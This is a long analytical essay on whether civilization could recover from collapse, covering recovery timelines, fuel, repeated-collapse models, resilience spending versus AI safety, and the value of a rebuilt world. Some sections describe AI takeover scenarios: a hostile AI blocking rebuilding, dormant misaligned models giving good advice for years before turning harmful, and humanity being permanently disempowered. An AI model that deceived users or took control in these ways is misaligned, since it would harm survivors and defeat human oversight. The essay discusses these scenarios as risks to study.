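Rodriguez tried to estimate recovery times in an unfinished draft, which she published in 2022 with a warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. She assumed the worst plausible setback short of extinction, a return to hunting and gathering. She thought farming would probably reappear, because people in several regions had invented it independently once the climate became warm and stable about 11,700 years ago.

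Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think that Rome or Song China (960–1279) came close, since both had growing trade, and Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez represented the wait for industry after farming begins with an exponential distribution:

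P(wait longer than t years) = e^(−t / 10,000)

This gives an average of 10,000 years and a 90% range of roughly 500 to 30,000 years. A more pessimistic version, which assumes that an industrial revolution as early as Britain's had only a 1-in-10 chance of happening, gives an average of 90,000 years. A single industrial revolution is not enough evidence to tell which version is right.

She then argued that survivors would progress 3 to 90 times faster than their ancestors, since they would have books, scrap metal and working examples of machines. Her best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000. Species like ours face a natural extinction risk of perhaps 1 in 870,000 a year, which adds up to little even over those periods, so she put the chance of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%. That calculation leaves out man-made disasters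 and the possibility that survivors stop progressing. She has since become more worried about stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for many thousands of years.

The speed-up is the most important number in her estimate and the hardest to check. One reason to expect a large speed-up is that many inventions came late because nobody had thought of them. Medieval Europeans, for example, had wood and wheels for centuries before they used wheelbarrows. Survivors would already know that antibiotics and electric motors are possible, and roughly how they work. More recently, China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in around 50 years by adopting technology that other countries already had. But China could buy machines and send students abroad, while survivors of a global collapse would have books but no teachers or suppliers.

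The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. If 99% of people died, the 80 million left would match the world's population in about 2500 BC, but they would still have many buildings, tools and libraries, and would probably include some chemists and aircraft engineers. MacAskill thinks they would probably re-industrialise, though it might take centuries. Haydn Belfield, in a 2023 chapter on collapse and existential risk, also considers both extinction and permanent collapse unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thinks the political and ethical systems of a recovered world matter more, which is a separate moral question.

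All three rely on much the same evidence, and Belfield advised Rodriguez, whose work was part of a larger project by MacAskill. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

### Whether survivors would have enough fuel

MacAskill's main reservation is about coal. Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with picks and simple pumps, and people have since burned much of the world's easiest coal and oil. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) concludes that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

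Wood could replace coal only on a small scale. An acre of well-managed woodland gives about as much heat each year as a tonne of coal. Britain mined around 15 million tonnes in 1800, so replacing that coal would have taken 6 million hectares of woodland, about a quarter of the island of Great Britain. Replacing the roughly 225 million tonnes mined in 1900 would have taken four times the island's entire area. An early industrial economy could run on wood in a large, thinly populated, forested country, but a shortage of land would soon limit its growth. Charcoal can replace coal in ironmaking, and Brazil makes some of its iron this way today, using charcoal from plantations.

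Costly energy could also stop the recovery rather than just slow it. If output grows more slowly than population, people get poorer on average until hunger stops population growth. Most societies before 1800 seem to have lived close to that limit, and Britain escaped it partly because coal was cheap.

The shortage of fuel and metal may be less severe than it sounds. The world still has about a trillion tonnes of known coal reserves, including some in open pits where people could dig by hand. Buildings and vehicles contain millions of tonnes of steel, copper and aluminium, and melting scrap takes much less energy than smelting ore. Survivors would also know about hydroelectric power from the start. A population of 80 million would need far less fuel than today's 8 billion people.

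The dispute is therefore more about how quickly civilization could recover than whether it could, at least after a collapse in the near future. MacAskill recommends leaving easily mined coal in the ground as a precaution, which would take little extra effort because climate policy calls for the same thing.

### A 2026 model of repeated collapse

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models repeated collapse and recovery, whereas most of these writers ask whether civilization would recover once. It simulates ten imagined futures for 1,000 years each and measures the "duty cycle", the share of that time in which civilization is active.

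In each active year, technology grows by a fixed amount and civilization uses up a fixed amount δ of its stock of resources. Write S₀ for the size of the stock at the start. A collapse comes when the stock runs out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes, which has a fixed chance each year. After a collapse, two numbers control the recovery:

- The **recovery delay** is the number of years in which nothing grows and nobody uses any resources.
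- The **recovery fraction** is the share of the original stock S₀ that civilization has when it starts again.

Without random disasters, civilization's first active period lasts S₀/δ years, where S₀ is the starting stock and δ is the amount used each year. Every later active period lasts (recovery fraction × S₀)/δ years. In the "Living with the Land" scenario, the stock starts at 600, civilization uses 2.5 a year, the recovery fraction is 10% and the delay before recovery is 100 years. Civilization therefore collapses after 240 years, then alternates between 100 dormant years and 24 active ones. It is active for 38% of the 1,000 years, the same share Blanco and colleagues found in their simulations.

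They report that the recovery fraction and the depletion rate were the most influential numbers across the futures that collapse, except for one future dominated by random disasters. The same division shows what each change does in "Living with the Land":

| Change | Active years after each collapse | Share of 1,000 years active | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 38% | 7 |
| Recovery fraction raised from 10% to 80% | 192 | 70% | 3 |
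| Recovery delay cut from 100 years to 5 | 24 | 86% | 27 |
| Depletion rate cut from 2.5 to 0.1 | No collapse | 100% | 0 |

In this future, a shorter delay increases active time more than a larger recovery fraction does, but only with civilization collapsing 27 times. The duty cycle is therefore a poor measure of success on its own.

Several of the results follow directly from the assumptions. Two of the ten futures never collapse because Blanco and colleagues gave them no depletion and no random disasters. In the other eight, civilization always restarts after the delay, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely recovery is. The amount of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect, but only because technology in the model doesn't help anyone find or save resources. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and say they chose the recovery numbers to fit each story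 rather than basing them on observation.

They also argue that seed vaults and stores of knowledge would raise the recovery fraction. In the equations, however, that fraction replenishes a stock of resources, and a library can't replenish coal. It might help people use the remaining resources more efficiently or restart sooner, which would correspond to a lower depletion rate or a shorter delay in the model. The model shows that slow depletion and fast rebuilding both matter, but it doesn't estimate how much any real vault or archive would help.

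### The chance of recovery after an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe can end badly in more ways than the models above allow for. Sienicki and Sienicki define Q as the probability, given a civilization-scale AI catastrophe, of avoiding all three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Total existential risk is then:

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe)

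The second term covers gradual disempowerment, in which nothing visibly collapses. Sienicki and Sienicki give no number for Q. They also warn against multiplying separate estimates of the chance of avoiding each of the three outcomes, because the outcomes share causes. For example, an AI that keeps control of the world's industry could bring about any of them.

Rodriguez's survival estimates cover only the first of the three outcomes. A million people living under an AI's control would count as a success in her first study but as a failure in Q.

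Q, the chance of recovery after a catastrophe, can also fall while the world gets safer. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from which humanity recovers 95% of the time, and a 2% chance of a takeover from which it recovers 10% of the time. Q is then 78%, and the total risk of a catastrophe without recovery is 2.2%. If better biosecurity halves the chance of the pandemic, that total risk falls to 2.0%, but Q drops to 67% because takeovers make up a larger share of the remaining catastrophes. Someone who judged policies by Q alone would therefore reject the biosecurity improvement.

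Sienicki and Sienicki add that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Greece, for example, went 400 years without writing and then recovered. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to name what would keep blocking recovery. An AI that remains in control is a much stronger candidate than exhausted coal, which is a weak one for the reasons above.

### Seeds, manuals, tools and archives

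**Seed vaults.** War in Syria cut researchers off from a gene bank near Aleppo, and in 2015 they began withdrawing duplicate seeds from the Svalbard vault to rebuild the collection in Morocco and Lebanon. They had aircraft, laboratories and trained staff, which survivors of a collapse might lack. A typical sample holds about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed yields 40 more, three harvests would produce 32 million, enough to sow about 8 hectares. People who needed food in the first year would have to get seed from farms and grain stores.

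The vault would be most useful later, when farmers need a variety that resists a new disease or suits a changed climate. Small local stores of non-hybrid seeds would be more useful early on, because seeds saved from hybrid maize don't grow true to type. Blanco and colleagues also mention a BioVault in Dubai that freezes cells from threatened animals. It may preserve species for a distant future, but the cells need constant deep cooling and wouldn't help survivors grow food.

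**Manuals.** A short, well-chosen manual could save many lives for very little money. People need only simple materials to boil water, keep latrines away from wells, wash their hands with soap and treat diarrhoea with sugar, salt and clean water, but until recently they didn't understand why most of these measures work. In *The Knowledge*, Dartnell tries to collect the minimum information needed to rebuild an industrial society, including how to make lime, glass and acids.

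Written instructions are less helpful for skills that people learn by practice. In the 2000s, for example, the United States needed more of a material codenamed Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, but the factory was gone, the records were incomplete and most of the experts had retired. Relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars. Survivors of a collapse would have far fewer resources. Training people in forging, midwifery or seed saving now, and having them teach others, might therefore help survivors more than building another library.

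An archive also has to be found and understood. Nobody could read the script of Mycenaean Greece from its disappearance until 1952. Blanco and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on how to warn people thousands of years from now about buried nuclear waste. Some of those methods pass the warning on through schools and institutions, while others rely on objects that whoever digs them up can understand without other help. For a collapse that lasted one or two generations, printing many copies in several languages would probably be enough.

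Hand tools are useful from the first day, don't need a supply chain, and let people make better tools. Someone can fire clay bricks over wood, build a kiln from them, and use it to make stronger bricks for a hotter kiln. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from little more than clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and published instructions that many hobbyists have since followed. Their projects show that the steps are possible, but the hobbyists could buy food and electricity, so it remains unclear whether hungry people would have time for this work.

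Hanson's warning about scale also applies to tool stockpiles. Fifty people need axes, needles and hoes, but a lathe becomes useful only in a town with a smith and some surplus food. Since sheds and hardware shops already hold billions of hand tools, a stockpile would matter most on a remote island or in a region where fire or bombing had destroyed the existing tools.

An archive on the Moon would be safe from wars, floods and looters. The Arch Mission Foundation sent a 30-million-page library, etched on thin nickel discs, aboard an Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019, and the discs may have survived. But survivors couldn't fetch a disc without rockets, and Musk's proposed archives have the same flaw. A waterproof box of printed manuals in every town would do far more to help survivors recover.

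Preparation of this kind probably changes how fast people recover more than whether they do. If Rodriguez is right that recovery is at least 97% likely, even perfect preparation could raise that probability by at most 3 percentage points. The effect could be larger if her estimate is too optimistic. A faster recovery also leaves less time for a second disaster. The best measures seem to be cheap, widely distributed ones such as manuals, local seeds and practical training.

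### When AI outlasts the collapse

None of these measures would let people rebuild if a hostile AI remained and wanted to stop them. Survivors could recover only if the AI had been defeated, had broken down, had left, or had never cared what they did.

An AI without factories would eventually stop running, because processors, disks and cooling pumps fail after years or decades, and modern chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. If an AI had destroyed industry before it could run its own, survivors might only need to outlast its spare parts, perhaps for a few decades. That is shorter than the recovery times above, but longer than the food in most shelters would last. Waiting would not help if the AI had robots that could make more robots.

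Surviving computers and robots could greatly help people rebuild. Many AI models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer without a network, and a solar panel could power the computer for years. A village with such a model could ask why its kiln keeps cracking or how to set a broken arm, and get answers a book might not contain. These models could replace some of the missing teachers. Working robots could do heavy labour while people learned to farm. Because this equipment would eventually fail, survivors should use it early to copy out the information they will need later.

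The same equipment could also endanger survivors. Gruetzemacher warns about dormant copies, so switching on a data centre, or even a salvaged robot, might restart the system that caused the collapse. Survivors would have few ways to tell whether a model had been tampered with, and a misaligned one might give good advice for years before giving bad advice on something important. A model tested before the catastrophe and stored on a computer that had never been connected to a network would be safer. Survivors could check its answers against printed manuals, and they shouldn't let it control machinery.

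Leftover AI could also bring back the original danger. Earlier civilizations that collapsed had to rediscover what they had lost, but people who found intact chips and model files could have powerful AI again long before they had courts, laboratories or a government able to oversee it. Some groups would be tempted to use it because it would give them a large advantage over their neighbours. Destroying the files would remove that risk, but also much of the help AI could give, and scattered survivors would find it hard to agree on whether to destroy them.

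## Cost-effectiveness models that compare resilience with AI safety work

Money spent on seeds, radios or food plans could instead go towards preventing an AI catastrophe. Two papers by David Denkenberger of ALLFED and three co-authors compare these uses of money. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers preparations for losing electricity and industry worldwide. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) considers foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, which could feed people during a nuclear winter. Both papers find with at least 98% confidence that the next dollar does more long-term good if spent on resilience than on AI safety, but neither covers sealed refuges.

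### How the models work

For resilience, both papers multiply the same few quantities. In simplified form:

**Value per dollar = yearly chance of the catastrophe × years the preparation lasts × share of long-term potential lost × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost**

"Long-term potential" means all the value humanity could still achieve. In the formula P × ΔR × V, the first two terms together are P, and the next two correspond to ΔR × V.

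Each paper runs the calculation with two sets of inputs. One set combines Denkenberger's estimates with answers from the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference (in the industry paper) or from a small survey of researchers (in the food paper). The other set comes from co-author Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The table gives average values for the worst catastrophe in each paper, which is a worldwide loss of industry in the industry paper and a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia in the food paper.

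| Input | Industry, poll | Industry, Sandberg | Food, survey | Food, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the preparation lasts | 25 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% | 30% | 20% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $40 million |

Sandberg's inputs for industry give 0.09% × 20 × 7% × 3%, or about 0.0038%. Spending $50 million would therefore save about 4 parts in 100,000 of humanity's long-term potential, or a little under one trillionth per dollar.

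These averages are very uncertain, so the papers give each input a range. In the poll version, for example, the yearly chance of losing industry worldwide runs from 0.01% to 1%. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times. The "confidence" that resilience beats AI safety is the share of draws in which it does. This figure doesn't account for the possibility that the ranges or the formula are wrong.

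The AI half of the model, which builds on earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and others, estimates what one more safety researcher achieves. With the 2022 inputs, AI has a chance of between 5 and 6% of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a century. About 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. The next recruit achieves 1.4 times as much as the average person in that doubling, and eventually brings the equivalent of 2.3 researchers into the field, counting the recruit. A career costs $6 million. The value per dollar is then:

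5.4% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ $6 million ≈ 1.7 trillionths

Five hundred careers at $6 million each cost $3 billion, which is also the total AI safety spending that both papers assume.

### What the models found

The next table shows the value of each dollar spent, in trillionths of humanity's long-term potential, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The last three rows give the confidence that resilience is more cost-effective than AI safety work, followed by the ratio of their average values.

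| Result | Industry, poll | Industry, Sandberg | Food, survey | Food, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of resilience, averaged over the programme | 0.4–3,000 | 0.1–8 | 2–2,000 | 30–800 |
| Value of AI safety | 0.008–5 | 0.008–5 | 0.02–10 | 0.02–10 |
| Next dollar | Over 99% (5,000) | 99% (20) | 98% (400) | 99% (100) |
| Whole programme | 95% (100) | 76% (0.2) | 92% (20) | 97% (10) |
| Last dollar of the programme | 88% (20) | 50% (0.05) | 84% (6) | 93% (4) |

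In Sandberg's result for the whole industry programme, resilience is more valuable than AI safety in 76% of the draws, but its average value is only a fifth of AI safety's because AI safety is enormously valuable in a few draws. Someone who wants the highest expected value should therefore choose AI safety here.

The very high confidence for the next dollar depends on assuming logarithmic returns, which means that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Denkenberger and his co-authors put past spending on the industry programme at under $100,000, so the next dollar would be worth 300 times as much as the last dollar of a $30 million programme.

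Early money could well be that valuable if it pays for simple measures. The 2021 paper proposes ten large shortwave stations and 4,000 receivers with backup power, for about $5 million. 80% of the world's people could then reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. By comparison, protecting the American grid alone against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion.

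On the estimates Denkenberger and colleagues use, resilient foods and AI safety both deserve more money, even from someone who cares only about people alive now. They cite a figure of $0.20 to $400 per life saved by preparing resilient foods for a 10% fall in the world's food supply. Their model of AI safety work gives $16 to $12,000 per life. For comparison, they quote $900 to $7,000 per life for global health charities.

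### Where the estimates are weakest

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. The reviewers gave the paper overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The lowest score came from Alex Bates, an award-winning cost-effectiveness analyst according to *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*.

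Bates's most damaging criticism is that it is "prima facie absurd" to expect about $86 million of research and planning to remove roughly 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. The budget leaves out the cost of producing and distributing the food after the war, and the model seems to assume that distribution networks survive. Denkenberger's team replied that planning ahead would keep that later spending much lower than the cost of relying on stored food, but agreed that their estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

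Bates also questions the logarithmic returns. If a food is useful only once it is fully developed, the first dollars achieve nothing until the rest are spent. The team answered that early research is cheap and raises the odds of success. This argument is convincing for choosing which foods to study, but less so for building factories to make them.

The estimates of long-term damage rest on even less evidence. Only 8 of the 32 researchers whom ALLFED approached answered the food survey. Four of the eight had ties to ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. In the conference poll, half of the audience chose the range "10% to 100%", and each of those answers was counted as 30%.

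Survey respondents estimated, on average, that even a sudden 10% fall in food production would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%. Sandberg's average was 0.03%, over 400 times lower. One of the survey's examples of such a shortfall was an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, after which humanity continued to industrialise. A similar shock today might start a nuclear war, but 13% still looks far too high as an average. This is a serious problem because the results of the survey version are more sensitive to this input than to any other.

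Even the 7% figure for a worldwide catastrophe is higher than Rodriguez's estimates would suggest, since she thought eventual recovery was at least 97% likely. But the papers also count harms other than a failure to recover. Survivors might have worse values or live under a global totalitarian government, and a later AI might make those values permanent. The 2021 paper also notes that losing industry would delay advanced AI, which would give bad values time to fade. Some people who expect current AI development to end in disaster might see that delay as a benefit, but the models don't include the possibility that a collapse improves the long-term future.

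Denkenberger and his co-authors tested their results by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when they changed four to seven inputs at once in the industry paper and three to five in the food paper. But they had chosen the ranges themselves and did not vary the AI safety inputs.

*Speedrun*, a short evaluation by Marie Buhl of the research group Rethink Priorities, is far less favourable to resilient foods. It gives an "extremely rough" estimate that pilot projects for scaling them up quickly would cost $260 million for each 0.01% reduction in existential risk, with a 70% confidence interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The middle of the 2022 paper's ranges implies only about $0.6 million to $1.6 million for the same reduction. For AI safety, the middle of the range is about $220 million, so Buhl's estimate would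 make the two causes roughly equally cost-effective.

### What has changed by late 2026

Several inputs are now out of date, and the changes push in different directions.

| Input | In the models | By late 2026 | Which cause gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing industry worldwide | 0.09–0.3% a year | AI can break into well-protected simulated networks without help | Resilience |
| Total AI safety spending | $3 billion | Probably heading well beyond that | Resilience |
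| Existential risk from AI | 5–6% in a century | Hubinger gives over 10% within a decade for extinction alone | AI safety |
| Years the preparation lasts | 20–75 | Perhaps only until superintelligence arrives | AI safety |
| Earlier spending on resilience | Under $100,000 for industry, under $1 million for food | Higher, so the cheapest opportunities may have gone | AI safety |

How long the preparations stay useful may matter most. The food paper notes that very advanced AI would end the value of resilient foods early, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. Sandberg nevertheless expected the preparations to last 75 years on average, and the most pessimistic value the team tested in his version was 30 years. If superintelligence arrives in ten years, even 30 is three times too long. The preparations would remain useful for longer if AI progress stalled, or if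 a collapse stopped it.

A rough calculation shows how easily the conclusion could change. In Sandberg's version, the next dollar for resilient foods is worth 100 times as much as a dollar for AI safety. If existential risk from AI is five times higher than the model assumes, the ratio falls to 20. Also cutting the useful period from 75 years to 10 lowers it to about 2.7. If AI safety spending then reaches $30 billion, the ratio rises tenfold to 27, but it returns to 2.7 if resilience spending has grown from $1 million to $10 million. These changes are illustrative, but none is far-fetched, and a more realistic cost for the food programme could make AI safety the better use of the next dollar. The models therefore provide much stronger support for spending some money on resilience than for ranking the two causes.

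### Refuges and the judgement of funders

In his 2014 review of disaster shelters, Beckstead ranked refuges below both biosecurity and efforts to make food and industry more resilient. He did so without a model, after 32 hours of research funded by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Besides the objections he repeated in his 2015 paper, he pointed out that biosecurity would also help against smaller pandemics, which are much more likely than one engineered to kill everyone.

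Cost supports the same conclusion. His review compares 1,000-person shelters from the companies Vivos and Radius Engineering. Vivos shelters cost $6 million to $20 million each, or $6,000 to $20,000 a person, and Radius shelters cost $17,000 to $80,000 a person. A $100 million food programme costs just over one cent for each person on Earth, though this pays for plans and research, not food.

In the 2022 model, each dollar spent on AI safety work saves about 1.7 trillionths of humanity's long-term potential, so $2 billion saves about 0.34%. Jebari's refuge for 150 people would cost the same amount and would have to save as much to be equally cost-effective. If there were a 1% chance during the refuge's lifetime of a catastrophe that killed everyone outside it, the refuge would have to bring about a full recovery in about a third of those cases. If existential risk from AI is five times higher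 than the model assumes, the refuge would be less cost-effective than AI safety work even if it always brought about a full recovery. Cheap bioshelters or stores on inhabited islands would have to save much less to match AI safety work.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is ALLFED's main donor, according to a commenter who is evidently Denkenberger. The comment appears under *Introducing Impact List* (2026), a post about a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the commenter says he supports ALLFED because of the long-term effects. His support shows that he takes the argument for resilience seriously, but not that he accepts the models' ratios. The commenter also concedes that outside analyses put ALLFED's work closer to equal with AI safety in cost-effectiveness.

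In their reply to the Unjournal's reviewers, Denkenberger and his co-authors calculated that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the least valuable grant that Open Philanthropy would still make. It's more likely that the model overestimates the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods than that a major funder has missed such an extraordinary opportunity.

### AI as a rival cause and as a source of collapse

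The website had classified ALLFED as disaster relief, but the commenter argued that it belonged nearer to AI risk, partly because it works on dangers that AI could cause, such as extreme pandemics. The two models omit this connection. In them, AI safety prevents existential catastrophes from AI, and resilience reduces the harm from disasters with other causes. The industry paper mentions that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. The food paper compares its approach to studying "two separate universes", one with a catastrophe that blocks the sun and one with an AI catastrophe.

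Including AI-driven collapses would raise the estimated value of resilience most. If AI added a 2% chance of a worldwide loss of industry over the next ten years, or 0.2% a year, the yearly chance in Sandberg's version would rise from 0.09% to 0.29%, and the value of preparing would roughly triple. The cost would hardly change, because people would need much the same radios, hand tools and farming instructions whatever caused the collapse.

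AI safety work would also gain value, because it could prevent some of these collapses, but it would gain much less. A 2% chance of losing 7% of humanity's long-term potential is an expected loss of 0.14%. The model already includes an expected loss of more than 5% from existential AI catastrophes, so adding these collapses would increase the loss that AI safety work could prevent by less than 3%.

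Two corrections reduce the advantage for resilience. First, the calculation should include only lesser AI-driven collapses, because food plans would not remove a superintelligence that had already taken over. Second, people who recovered would still have to survive the later development of AI. If they had a 50% chance of losing control of AI, saving them would be worth about half as much, and the tripling would shrink to a gain of about 60%.

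Resilience could have a larger effect if, as Gruetzemacher argues, it makes leaders more willing to shut down a dangerous AI in time. If preparation prevented one in every hundred existential AI catastrophes, it would save about 0.05% of humanity's long-term potential, 14 times the benefit of Sandberg's whole industry programme. But if the same preparation added one percentage point to the chance of a needless worldwide shutdown, the expected loss would be about 0.07%, more than the gain. The value of this effect therefore depends on whether leaders can recognise a rogue AI, which the officials in RAND's exercise struggled to do.

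## Moral arguments about the value of a recovered civilization

The value of saving people from an AI catastrophe is uncertain, and not only because the survivors might later lose control of AI. A survival-only measure helps humans survive without improving how they live or govern themselves afterwards, so its long-term value depends on what the survivors and their descendants do. A refuge that saved humanity would have done enormous good if the survivors and their descendants built a free and peaceful civilization, and perhaps enormous harm if they built a cruel one that lasted.

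This uncertainty is about V in the formula P × ΔR × V. Let V be 0 for extinction and 1 for the future that humanity can expect if it develops advanced AI without a collapse or loss of control. V could rise above 1 if a collapse somehow improved humanity, or fall below 0 if the recovered civilization did more harm than good. GCRI points out that a catastrophe does permanent damage unless survivors return civilization to its previous course. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong et al., 2019) considers periods of up to trillions of years, over which small lasting differences matter a great deal.

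### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates two ways to improve the long-term future. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a percentage of the best feasible future. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future.

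MacAskill illustrates this with values of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which are close to his own views. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising Flourishing to 100% instead would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every near-term threat to survival.

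These figures compare complete solutions, which nobody knows how to achieve. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to change, and he is confident only that the two kinds of work have similar priority. The calculation still matters for refuges because it treats survival as worth no more than the future that follows.

MacAskill adds, crediting Philip Trammell, that a world in need of saving is likely to have a worse future than average, because it is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly led. Suppose half of possible worlds are well run, with a 1% chance of collapse and a V of 0.8, and the other half are badly run, with a 7% chance of collapse and a V of 0.4. The average V is 0.6, but most collapses happen in the badly run worlds, so the average V after a collapse is only 0.45. The lower figure applies to refuges because they help only after a collapse.

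This effect may be weaker for a collapse than for a narrowly avoided disaster. A collapse might remove the leaders who would stay in charge after a near miss, and it is much less certain whether their replacements would be any better.

### Harsher values and fewer people

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Beckstead argues that a disaster killing hundreds of millions of people could permanently damage civilization even if most people survived. People living through a collapse might accept a ruler who promised food and order, and that ruler might never give up power. Democracy, religious tolerance and the abolition of slavery spread mostly in the past few centuries, and nobody fully understands why. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees. If it lost 40% of its branches, it might live, but the owner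 couldn't be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

Christiano is more optimistic. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) quotes him as saying that a rebuilt civilization would recover "most of Earth's altruistic potential". He expects civilizations that keep reflecting on their values to end up with good ones. That would make V close to 1, but it assumes that the survivors' rulers allow such reflection.

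A reader of Beckstead's GiveWell post pointed out that the Black Death weakened serfdom in western Europe by making workers scarce. But many landlords east of the Elbe bound peasants more tightly to the land over the next few centuries, so the labour shortage had different results under different institutions. Beckstead replied that the Black Death came before the rapid progress he is worried about, so it can't show that such progress would survive a similar shock.

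The same reader noted that crises tend to cluster. The First World War arguably worsened the 1918 influenza pandemic and helped cause the Second World War. A collapse could leave survivors fighting over food and fuel, and a society that has to win wars may not stay tolerant. Loyalty to one's own side could harden into lasting hatred of outsiders. These effects make V more likely to be below 1 than above it, though nobody can measure by how much.

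Having fewer resources probably matters much less than what people do with the resources they eventually reach. If survivors kept having small families, as a researcher at the charity-research group CEARCH predicts in *Population After a Catastrophe*, the population would stay smaller, with less time and fewer people working on technology to avoid gradually dying out. But if civilization does recover, the delay itself matters little on a cosmic scale. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, considers delays to space settlement almost negligible unless they last for millions of years.

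### Warnings and extra time

A collapse caused by AI could make survivors more careful with AI. Beckstead doubts that warnings carry over from one kind of danger to another. For example, people often cite the 1918 pandemic as a reason to prepare for new diseases, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker here because survivors would have a warning about AI itself.

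Survivors would also have to know what had happened. In RAND's exercise, officials struggled to tell a rogue AI from a Chinese attack. If survivors wrongly blamed China, they might conclude that they needed more powerful AI weapons. Memories fade too, and rebuilding could take centuries. The League of Nations was founded to prevent another world war, but one began less than 20 years later, when most adults could still remember the first.

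Extra time might help too, if people used it to learn how to give AIs the goals they intend. A commenter on the GiveWell post suggested that a delay of a few hundred years might give institutions time to improve. Beckstead replied that it is hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives, and that a catastrophe might slow social progress as much as technical progress.

His answer is convincing for a deep collapse, because people relearning how to smelt iron can't run experiments on AI. A delay would help most after a shallow collapse that destroys chip factories but leaves universities, courts and most people unharmed. Researchers could then study existing models for years while nobody could train larger ones. But a disaster that mild would hardly need refuges, so the extra time is a poor reason to expect a high V in the cases where refuges matter.

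### Meeting AI a second time

A civilization that recovers will probably learn to build advanced AI again, and may lose control of it. Let s be the chance that a civilization gets through this stage safely, and c the chance that it collapses during it. In all other cases it permanently loses control. If survivors recover from each collapse with probability R, and the odds are the same every time, then:

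V = s + c × R × V, which gives V = s / (1 − c × R)

With s at 50%, c at 10% and R at 95%, V is 0.55. If survivors remember what went wrong, s might rise to 70% and V to 0.77. If the collapse leaves behind hostile states racing to build AI first, s might fall to 30% and V to 0.33.

A race to develop powerful technology is a serious possibility. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik argues that disasters make war more likely and that war makes governments hurry to develop such technology. The Manhattan Project employed over 130,000 people during the Second World War, and later nuclear programmes also grew out of conflicts. Beckstead likewise thinks a misaligned superintelligence is more likely if less careful scientists develop AI for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

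Today's civilization faces this danger too. If its chance of getting through safely is 50%, its future is also worth only 0.55, and a collapse followed by a complete recovery would lose very little. The second encounter with AI therefore makes recovery less valuable than preventing an AI takeover, but it makes a recovered civilization worse than the present one only if the recovered civilization is less likely to get through safely.

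### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give an argument that seems to count against helping civilization reach that stage again. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her could result in her death rather than a broken bone.

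Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any failure that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

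Together, these premises imply that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. The first is the easiest to doubt, because a climber who might reach the top could need the chalk to get there. They reply that near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve, since it depends on fallible people and each improvement is harder than the last. This is a good reason to expect some failures, but it doesn't show that a catastrophic one is certain.

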